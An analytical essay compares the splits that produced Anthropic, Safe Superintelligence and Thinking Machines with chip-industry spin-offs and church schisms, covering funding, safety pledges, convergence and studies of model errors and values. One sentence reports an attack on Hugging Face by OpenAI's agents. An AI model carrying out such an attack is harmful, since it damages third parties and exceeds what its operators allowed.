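Some people in the AI safety movement now say that Anthropic has failed by its founders' standard. They argue that the founders sped up the field at OpenAI by scaling up GPT-3, then sped it up again by creating a second well-funded competitor. In their view, safety was always the reason given for building the next model sooner. Anthropic's filing lends them some support. Zvi reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.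 The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's stated purpose with "Don't be evil", the old motto that Google included in its 2004 prospectus and later struggled to live up to.

Anthropic's products and funding have plainly converged with OpenAI's, but the charge that its founders betrayed their principles is weaker. They never promised to stay small, and at OpenAI they had argued for building at the frontier. They did promise to pause, and they withdrew that promise. Whether Anthropic now does things its founders once condemned also depends on why they left in 2020. If they left because they distrusted Altman, they could run a very similar company without contradicting their reasons for leaving.

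Amodei's defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a competitor that behaves well and still succeeds makes its rivals copy it. Safety frameworks are the usual example. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after that. The order fits his claim, but governments were asking labs for such policies at the time and outside researchers had proposed the idea, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published theirs without Anthropic's example.

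A better example comes from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI explicitly tied its pledge to Anthropic's, but it also had its own reasons to make one that month, because investigators were looking into its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It is also easier to pledge access than to have evaluators working inside the company.

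Restraint has been harder to spread between labs than written safety policies. Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic was selling its own chatbot by March 2023. Anthropic's example can also weaken other labs' commitments, since a lab that wanted to drop an awkward promise after February 2026 could point out that even Anthropic had already done so.

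## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: two younger splits from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and started their own labs. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, while Murati's Thinking Machines offered developers a tool in its first year. Each lab could become more like OpenAI, stay different, fail, or rejoin OpenAI, either as a whole or as its founders go back one by one. It is too early to know which will happen, but Thinking Machines has already lost founders to OpenAI, and Sutskever has begun to doubt part of his original plan.

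### One goal and one product

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, Fortune reported. On its website, SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, and says its business model insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to make its AI more capable "as fast as possible" while always keeping its safety work ahead of those capabilities. The statement specifies no dangerous capability, no test and no condition under which the company would stop, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that SSI had let its safety work fall behind.

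Sutskever also thought he had a better research idea. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on". He has kept the details secret. In November 2025 he argued that AI companies had all come to rely on bigger models, which some readers took to mean that progress from size was over. According to The Decoder, he then clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This part of his break with OpenAI is a strategic disagreement about which method will work, and research results could eventually settle it.

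Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has relied on money from investors instead of customers. Its *Updates* (2025) records a first round of $1 billion in September 2024. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. SSI had about 20 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, so the valuation was about $1.6 billion per employee.

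In mid-2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever turned it down. Gross left on 29 June and joined Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive, and Levy became president. Sutskever wrote to staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

A year later he wanted much more compute. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and said that access to its new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement gave no sum, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). That would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, for a staff of roughly 50. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* predicts that Nvidia will get its money back when SSI buys its chips. Nvidia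 also supplies and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but unlike SSI, they have revenue to help pay for the computers.

### Straight to superintelligence, or by steps

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He replied, "Maybe." He still saw a strong argument for it, because a company that sells products has to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, while a lab that stays out can wait until it is ready. But he said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because he thought it would be valuable for people to see the most powerful AI at work, which reading an essay about it could not match.

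Patel added his own argument that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He then described a superintelligence much less finished than the word suggests, which might resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and becomes a programmer or a doctor partly by trial and error. If he is right, a lab can't complete its one product in private, because some of the learning has to happen after release.

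Sutskever also said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. His reason was that even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine how powerful it will become. Patel had just described gradual release as the explicit thinking of OpenAI and Anthropic, which release weaker systems first so that the public can get used to them. Sutskever has therefore moved towards his old employer's view on how to release AI, although he had no customers to satisfy.

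SSI has not formally changed its plan. The Nvidia announcement, eight months after the interview, still called it a straight-shot lab with one product. But that wording came from the standard company description at the end of a press release, and people often copy those descriptions from one release to the next.

Patel also asked how SSI, which had by then raised $3 billion in total, could compete when public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that other labs use much of their computing to serve customers, need large sales and engineering staffs, and divide their research among many projects. A lab with no product avoids these costs, and he thought SSI had enough computing power to prove its idea, though he conceded that building the very best system takes more. At that stage, SSI will face the same computing costs that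 led OpenAI to look for large investors.

### Scoring a lab that has released nothing

SSI released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its first 29 months, to 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 38% that month, but had cut it to 5% by November. Globes, which reported Baker's claim, also wrote that investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though it gave this only as an estimate. Such pressure would matter if real, because SSI's insulation depends on its investors' patience.

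SSI has kept its promise to avoid product cycles for almost two and a half years, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sold nothing at first. OpenAI did not sell access to its models until it was more than four years old, and Anthropic launched Claude about two years after it was founded. Both labs had published papers by their second anniversaries, so SSI is unusually secretive even compared with other splinter labs in their early years.

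An invented calculation shows how little this kind of record proves. Suppose that half of all labs with a promise like SSI's would keep it under pressure and half would break it. While money is plentiful, nearly all of them can keep it. Say that after 30 months 95% of the firm half and 85% of the other half are still selling nothing. The chance that a lab with nothing for sale belongs to the firm half is

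0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53

which is hardly more than the 50% we started with. Now suppose that the money has almost run out and a competitor is selling something similar, and that under these conditions 80% of the firm half and 20% of the other half hold out. The same calculation gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. With about $8 billion raised and 50 people to pay, SSI is much closer to the first situation, whereas most of the congregations that founded the Orthodox Presbyterian Church lost their buildings at the start.

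The other dimensions are just as hard to score. A lab that put safety first and a lab that had quietly stopped working on it could both have a short mission statement and no publications. SSI discourages its employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn, so a count of job moves like SignalFire's would miss many of them. SSI's finances are also unclear. FutureSearch found company profiles that put its total funding anywhere from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and one that invented $1.2 million in revenue.

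This obscurity has advantages for SSI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that people will judge a lab by its product and revenue once it has them, and that a lab with neither is safe from that judgment. But the lab also misses a lot of evidence that it might be wrong. Shockley had sales figures for his diode, even if he ignored them. SSI's researchers can test their ideas on their own computers, but no customer can tell them that the result is less useful or less safe than they think.

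Of the four outcomes, a difference from OpenAI fits SSI best so far, though it is too early to say whether the difference will last. SSI resembles the withdrawn sects that Wilson thought less likely to soften than those that seek converts, except that outsiders supply its money and chips. It has become more like OpenAI in its need for computing power, and Sutskever has come closer to OpenAI's view of gradual release. He refused to sell the company, and OpenAI has not taken it back. Failure is harder to rule out, because outsiders would not know if the research had gone badly while the company still had money.

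### Models that customers can change

Thinking Machines first said it aimed to make AI systems that more people could understand and adapt to their own needs, according to tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih*, a Croatian article based on a CNBC report. It never promised to avoid customers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

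Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. Researchers and programmers use it to fine-tune models, or train existing models further on their own examples. In June 2026 Murati described a second project, a model that takes in sound, text and video continuously and responds almost at once, without waiting for a prompt. She compared it to a tandem bike and contrasted it with AI that advances on its own and leaves civilization behind, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). She planned to release it publicly later that year.

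In July the company released Inkling, its first model with public weights. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the lab acknowledged that Inkling was not the best model available and offered it as a model for companies to fine-tune.

Publishing those weights sets Thinking Machines apart from OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed. But a lab that is behind gives up less by publishing its weights, because customers who want the strongest model will go elsewhere anyway. It also gets to offer something that OpenAI won't. OpenAI itself released GPT-2 in full, then became more closed as its models became more valuable. Publishing the weights of a model good enough to take OpenAI's customers would be stronger evidence of Thinking Machines'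 commitment to openness.

It may need such a model to pay for its plans. It raised $2 billion in July 2025. In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount, and Thinking Machines agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion or more. Thinking Machines could rent the capacity and spread the cost over many years, but it would still need far more revenue or investment than it has announced.

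In her June interview, Murati also gave a reason for the lab's openness that has more to do with OpenAI's failings than with products. She was OpenAI's interim chief executive for three days after the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and she said the company would have "imploded" without her intervention because nobody had planned a transition. She concluded that governance "should not hinge on one person" and that sharing knowledge and tools would involve more people. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, reports her broader argument that AI has too few structural checks. Her explanation makes the split look more like a dispute over authority than it did when the lab opened, although she gave it more than a year after founding a competitor.

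Murati's own company may not meet that standard. According to press reports of its 2025 funding, her vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. If so, Thinking Machines depends on one person at least as much as OpenAI does, since OpenAI's non-profit can legally replace the directors who oversee Altman. Published weights let outsiders use and change a model but give them no say in what the company builds next.

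### The founders who went back

On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that Thinking Machines had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were all returning to OpenAI. Metz was another co-founder of Thinking Machines, and Schoenholz was an early member of its team. Simo said the move had been in preparation for several weeks.

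The two companies disagreed about Zoph's departure. A person close to Thinking Machines alleged to Wired that he had shared confidential information with competitors, which Wired could not verify. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, that she had dismissed him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns about him. Both companies had an interest in their version, since a company losing a senior executive would rather have dismissed him, and the company hiring him would rather he had chosen to leave. Neither account shows whether the three had changed their minds about how to build AI. They may have come to agree with OpenAI, lost confidence in Murati's company, or received a better offer.

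By June, Meta had also recruited five of Thinking Machines' founding members, in a campaign that reportedly began after Murati rejected a $1 billion takeover offer in 2025. Thinking Machines had started with about 30 people, so if all eight who left for Meta and OpenAI were there at the beginning, it had lost more than a quarter of its original team. It had also attracted senior people, including its chief scientist, John Schulman, and Soumith Chintala, who came from Meta and replaced Zoph.

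The studies of spin-offs and schisms would mostly miss founders who go back. Klepper traced where founders had worked before they started a firm, and Sutton and Chaves recorded what happened to whole denominations. Most Methodist Protestants returned in 1939 through their church's merger, but Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI without Thinking Machines, which released Inkling six months later. A study that counted only companies would record Thinking Machines as a surviving splinter and miss the founders' return.

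Returning was also easier for them than it would have been for Machen's ministers, who had left or lost their posts in the old church. Investors had paid most of the cost of starting the new lab, and OpenAI wanted its former researchers back. In Klepper and Thompson's model, people leave over smaller disagreements when founding a firm costs them less. The model doesn't include founders returning to their old employers, but a founder who can return to a good job risks less by leaving. Some AI founders may therefore leave over disagreements too minor to stop them from returning soon afterward.

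The evidence suggests that Thinking Machines differs from OpenAI in the openness of its main model, and that the company remains independent although part of its founding team has returned to OpenAI. It has not failed, but its record of openness is only a few months long. It had commercial ambitions from the start, so they are not a sign that it is becoming more like OpenAI. The company could survive by helping businesses adapt models that are good enough for their work, as the sort of niche lab that Noel Hurley exempted from his forecast of consolidation. Unlike SSI, it will soon learn whether anyone wants what makes it different, because developers can compare Inkling with a competitor's model and switch.

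## Which comparison fits the lab cases better

Research gives little support to the everyday reading, in which chip spin-offs come to resemble their parents and sects stay distinct. Several of Fairchild's best-known spin-offs specialized and kept their own ways of working, while the American Methodists soon relaxed their rule against slaveholding. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it did what Niebuhr would have expected of a growing sect. Under the everyday reading, the same decision might suggest that Anthropic had never been like a sect.

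The research does support more specific predictions, and the table compares six of them with the four splinter labs. "Both" marks a prediction that follows from both the chip research and the church research, so it can't help us choose between them.

| Prediction | Research | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of control or centralization comes before the split | Both | Cannot tell: Google had bought DeepMind, but almost no founder had worked there | Cannot tell: the Microsoft deal came first, but Amodei denies that it was the cause | Fits: Sutskever left six months after the board failed to remove Altman | Fits: Murati left within a year of the same crisis |
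| The splinter keeps most of what it inherited | Both | Cannot tell: the founders came from many places | Fits: it went on building large language models | Cannot tell: its research is secret | Fits: it also trains large models |
| Evidence settles the dispute | Chips | Cannot tell: DeepMind followed it into chatbots, but they had never quarrelled over those | Fits: products and funding converged, though disputes about risk remain | Cannot tell: Sutskever has warmed to gradual release but released nothing | Cannot tell: its first open model dates from July 2026 |
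| The splinter finds its own product or market | Chips | Fits: it sold language models years before DeepMind followed | Fails: it sells much the same products as OpenAI | Cannot tell: it sells nothing | Fits: it sells tools for adapting models |
| Growth and dependence on outsiders erode strict rules | Churches | Fits: it removed its cap on profits and became less open | Fits: it withdrew its promise to pause alone | Cannot tell: it has about 50 staff and no customers | Cannot tell: it was commercial from the start |
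| Relaxed rules provoke a stricter split | Churches | Fits: Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both claimed to put safety first | Cannot tell: it withdrew its promise only in February 2026 | Cannot tell: it has not publicly relaxed a rule | Cannot tell: it had few strict rules to relax |

Thirteen of the 24 entries are undecided, mostly because Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines are so young. Only one is a failure, partly because the predictions are loose. The predictions about evidence and about dependence on outsiders are inferences from the research, and nobody has tested them directly on firms or churches.

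### What both comparisons expect

In research on both spin-offs and schisms, people leave after power changes hands or becomes more centralized. Klepper and Thompson cite Olds Motor Works, an early car maker. Its founder, Ransom Olds, gave up control to an investor, Samuel Smith, to pay for the move into cars. He later clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and they forced him out in 1904. Six of the firm's seven spin-offs came after the dispute. Sutton and Chaves cite the Quakers, who split in 1827 when one party objected to a more centralized organization run by a few leaders.

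Microsoft had invested in OpenAI before Anthropic's founders left, and Altman had survived an attempt to remove him before Sutskever and Murati left. Research on either spin-offs or schisms could explain these departures, but the details fit less well. Olds and Fairchild were already in decline when most of their spin-offs' founders left, whereas OpenAI was growing fast. Sutton and Chaves found that one schism makes another less likely for a while, yet Sutskever left only three and a half years after Anthropic's founders.

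Readily available funding may explain both differences, since it makes leaving easier. Sutskever raised $1 billion within about three months of announcing SSI. A founder who can raise money that quickly doesn't have to win over existing congregations one at a time or wait for his employer to fail.

Anthropic's inheritance from OpenAI is harder to test, because Google and Meta also build large language models and all four companies use the Transformer. Like the planar process in chips, the Transformer is too widespread to be much evidence of which company descends from which.

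### Evidence, growth and stricter splits

The two comparisons explain in different ways why a splinter group changes course. In the disagreement model, its members learn what works, while in the theory of sects, they give way to outsiders they depend on. Either explanation could fit Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, because the company cited both what it had learned about its tests and the pressure from careless competitors.

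The rules a lab keeps can help show whether it is learning or giving way. A lab that is learning should drop the rules that don't work, whatever their effect on its business, while a lab that is giving way should drop the ones that hurt its business most. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have stopped it from building its next model, but kept its limits on military use, which lost it one large customer. OpenAI gave up its cap on profits, which had made it harder to raise money, and kept its non-profit's legal control, which has seldom obstructed investors. This pattern fits the church research better, although a rule can both hurt the business and be useless, and dropping such a rule is consistent with either explanation.

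A growing sect should also get on better with the society around it, but Anthropic did not in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described it as the most isolated of the AI leaders, though arguably also in the strongest position. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February, the same month Anthropic withdrew the promise. That summer the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

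Antagonism is only one part of a sect's tension with society, and Anthropic faced more of it even as the company's rules became more ordinary. Axios attributes some of the hostility to style, since Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational even when their positions are similar. Anthropic depends far more on business customers than on the Pentagon, and those customers kept paying premium prices.

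The religious comparison fits best when the new group is stricter than the one it left. Anthropic and SSI both promised more caution than OpenAI, and SSI gave up customers altogether. Some laser and chip founders also left to continue something their employer had dropped, as Omnichrome's did with Xerox's lasers, but they wanted to sell it. None of them treated the market itself as the corrupting influence, whereas Sutskever came close to doing so.

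### The labs' surroundings

Another explanation doesn't depend on ancestry. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that once a field of organizations has formed, its members grow more alike even as their leaders try to change them. They called this institutional isomorphism. If they are right, labs that face the same funders, regulators and professions will come to resemble one another regardless of who founded them or what they quarrelled about.

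*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how Powell became interested in conformity. In 1979 he was teaching at Yale's management school, where students wore jeans and bright colours. When consulting firms came to recruit, he saw students dash into the bathrooms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews three mechanisms, proposed by DiMaggio and Powell, that make organizations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from someone with power over an organization, such as a state that can punish it or a funder that can refuse it money. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when leaders who don't know what will work copy an organization that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas about the proper way to do things, which people learn in the same training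 and bring to the organizations they join.

New York's public television station, WNET, faced all of these. According to Harrison, it depended on government money that the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had reason to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who spread a few standard models from client to client. They suggested replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

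Coercive pressure on AI labs comes partly from the law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Investors can also apply pressure, especially when they supply the computers, as Amazon, Google and Nvidia do. Klepper and Thompson found a similar pattern in the car and chip industries, where founders could rarely finance their own firms and often took money from suppliers or customers.

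Google's response to ChatGPT looks mimetic, and researchers who move between labs carry professional norms with them. The three mechanisms can also explain why companies with no founding quarrel relax their rules. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons from its published principles, about a year after OpenAI had ended its ban on military uses. A theory of sects isn't needed to explain Google's decision, which weakens the case for using one to explain OpenAI's.

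Ordinary competition could have the same effect. Firms that buy the same chips and sell to the same customers may adopt similar methods because those methods work best, or because firms with other methods close. Institutional isomorphism is supposed to add a pressure to look like a proper organization even when doing so doesn't help the business.

The evidence for that extra pressure is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that most studies assume organizations become more alike, and only a few check whether they do. Researchers have also never agreed on which features of organizations are expected to become alike. One study of American colleges found that their programmes became less alike as the field matured. A study of British public organizations found that they largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice.

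Organizations can also adopt a new structure on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. It works only while outsiders trust the organization and don't look closely. A lab might publish a safety framework mainly to satisfy regulators while its engineers keep working as they did before. In that case the labs' documents would converge but their conduct would not change, whether it had differed between labs or had already been the same.

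### The letter and the accord

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control. The signers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other rivals. Anthropic joined them, and Altman said that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the text.

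This is a fairly good example of normative pressure, because people in one profession expressed the same worry even though they worked at companies with very different histories. But the signers were a minority of that profession. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, more than four times the number who signed across all the labs. A lab also gives up little by asking the government for a tool that doesn't yet exist.

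Two months later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories included three splinter labs, two much older technology companies and a chip maker, so their shared surroundings explain the list better than ancestry does. The pressure was only loosely coercive, because the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, a company that had recently lost three weeks of sales of its best models to export controls had good reason to sign. The accord also leaves plenty of room for decoupling, since a company can appoint an auditor and ignore the findings.

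Shared pressure did not always unite the labs. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied companies behind a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and according to Axios, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. Amodei wrote that he had never called for a ban on open models and considered the less capable ones "a public good", but he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous.

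Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but sharing a supplier and investor was not enough to make them take the same position. OpenAI sided with Google, its original rival, against Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. However, the letter is a poor guide to what the companies do, because OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic closer to each other than to Google or Meta?

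If ancestry matters most, OpenAI and Anthropic should be more similar to each other than either is to Google or Meta. If their surroundings matter most, all four should be about equally similar. If the 2020 quarrel still matters most, OpenAI and Anthropic should be unusually different. Researchers have measured several kinds of similarity across the labs, although none set out to answer this question.

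The evidence from ownership is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations with an outside body that can appoint directors, and neither Google nor Meta has such an arrangement. But the special share that protects Anthropic's founders from other shareholders is more like the shares that give Google's and Meta's founders extra votes than like anything at OpenAI.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. OpenAI led in both identifying and analysing risks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead in the summer of 2025. It gave Anthropic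 a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D.

OpenAI and Anthropic might lead because both have worried about the same dangers since their founders worked together. They were also the first two labs to publish frameworks, so they have had the longest to revise them. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk. Among the other companies, only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned even a related role.

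The AI companies also resemble the British public organizations, which complied more than they converged. All twelve companies had a framework, but their scores varied widely. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The frameworks were alike mostly in what they left out. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on plans to look for unknown dangers.

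Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards collectively. If each lab may relax its rules when another does, one lab's exception can spread to all of them, making their rules converge without anyone learning anything. These scores describe published promises, not conduct, and date from before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. They also involve judgement about what vague wording commits a company to.

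Tests of the models themselves suggest that general progress matters more than company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One of their datasets covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

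Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models err alike. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 0.602 of the questions that both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate is

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737

where the first two additions are the effects of each model's accuracy and the third is the extra effect when both are accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 0.022. If even models from one company are so little more alike than others, a link between two companies whose founders once worked together probably adds less still. Two models from Google and a smaller company, Writer, agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

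Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the test will record a shared error. The measure also ignores questions that only one model gets wrong, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes. It has each model answer difficult science questions five times. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.

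The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. Suppose two models get the same 10 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 6 of them, while on another 20 questions only one model is wrong. They agree on 6 out of 10, or 60%, by Kim and colleagues' measure, but on 6 out of 30, or 20%, by the newer measure. Models can therefore make very similar mistakes when both are wrong, even if they aren't both wrong very often.

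The models differ more clearly in the values they express. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put models in situations where two values conflict and sorted their responses into 26 value categories. Some values appeared 4.5 times as often in one model's responses as in another's. Anthropic's Claude models more often showed "ethical responsibility", while OpenAI's favoured "efficiency and resource optimization". Google's Gemini leaned towards "emotional depth", as did Grok, from xAI, the lab Musk founded in opposition to OpenAI.

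Other studies group the models differently. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices between values from eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemma ranked universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare) first. The other four, including GPT-5 Nano, Grok and Google's Gemini, ranked security first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were in different groups, but so were two models from Google. All eight ranked both values in their top three, so the groups differ less than their first choices suggest. Grok stood out most, choosing power in 42.8% of the comparisons that included it, against 5.3% for Claude.

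Rankings also depend on the list of values. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A company's influence on its models' values was hard to find on one list of six values. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same ranking except for the order of the last two values, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini ranked first the value that GPT-5.4 ranked last. The influence was visible on another list, of nine values, where the two Gemini models agreed more with each other than with either OpenAI model.

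*Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether a model's own values shape its answers without the model saying so. This leakage happened substantially more with Claude and Gemini than with GPT-5.5 in a task called Donation Bet. In a task about choosing activities, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed leakage, but Claude at its highest reasoning setting did not. The paper suggests that training on broad values, as with Claude's constitution, may encourage leakage more than training on procedural rules like those in OpenAI's Model Spec. But the researchers chose several tasks partly because Claude models showed leakage in early trials, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude.

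OpenAI and Anthropic look somewhat alike in legal form and in the effort they put into written safety rules. But in these studies, their models don't especially resemble each other. They share many errors with everyone else's models, and where they differ in values, each is sometimes closer to Google's than to the other. This is hard to reconcile with strong inheritance. Shared surroundings could explain fairly well what the models can do, but less well how they behave, which each company can still shape for itself.

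### Four labs and eleven years

The four splinter labs are not independent tests, because three came from the same parent and some people have worked at more than one. Sutskever helped found both OpenAI and SSI, and Schulman has worked at all of them except SSI. All four labs also operated during the same investment boom.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the church research gives an 80% chance that a growing lab will relax a founding rule, and the chip research gives 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so. If the two cases were independent, the odds in favour of the church research would rise by a factor of

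(0.8 / 0.5)² = 2.56

If both labs relaxed their rules for the same reason, such as the price of computing, they would count as about one case, and the factor would be only 1.6. The same evidence also supports a third explanation at least as well, which is that every company in the industry relaxes its rules, whatever its origins.

The labs are also very young. OpenAI is eleven and Anthropic is under six, while some holiness churches took about a lifetime to become worldly enough for their most conservative members to leave. Companies have no real counterpart to Niebuhr's main mechanism, in which children inherit their parents' religion without choosing it. The nearest would be employees who join for the salary after the founders' cause has become an ordinary business.

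Sutton and Chaves thought their argument about centralization probably extended to political parties, unions and social movements, because these also rely on voluntary commitment. AI labs pay their staff, often in shares that have become very valuable, so the argument fits them only partly. But OpenAI's board found in November 2023 that it could not run the company without its staff's consent.

Commentators also picked these famous comparisons after the splits had happened. Fairchild stands out because Intel succeeded, and few people would compare Anthropic to one of the many spin-offs that closed. Someone who began with Detroit's car makers, or with political parties that split over doctrine, might have made different predictions.

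Hindsight affects the table too. Anyone filling it in now knows that OpenAI took investors' money and that Anthropic withdrew its promise, and can choose predictions that fit. SSI offers a fairer test because nobody knows yet what it will do when its investors want a return. If it relaxes its rules only after experiments show that they don't work, the chip research will fit better. If it relaxes them when money runs short, the church research will fit better, unless labs that never made such promises are changing in the same way at the same time.
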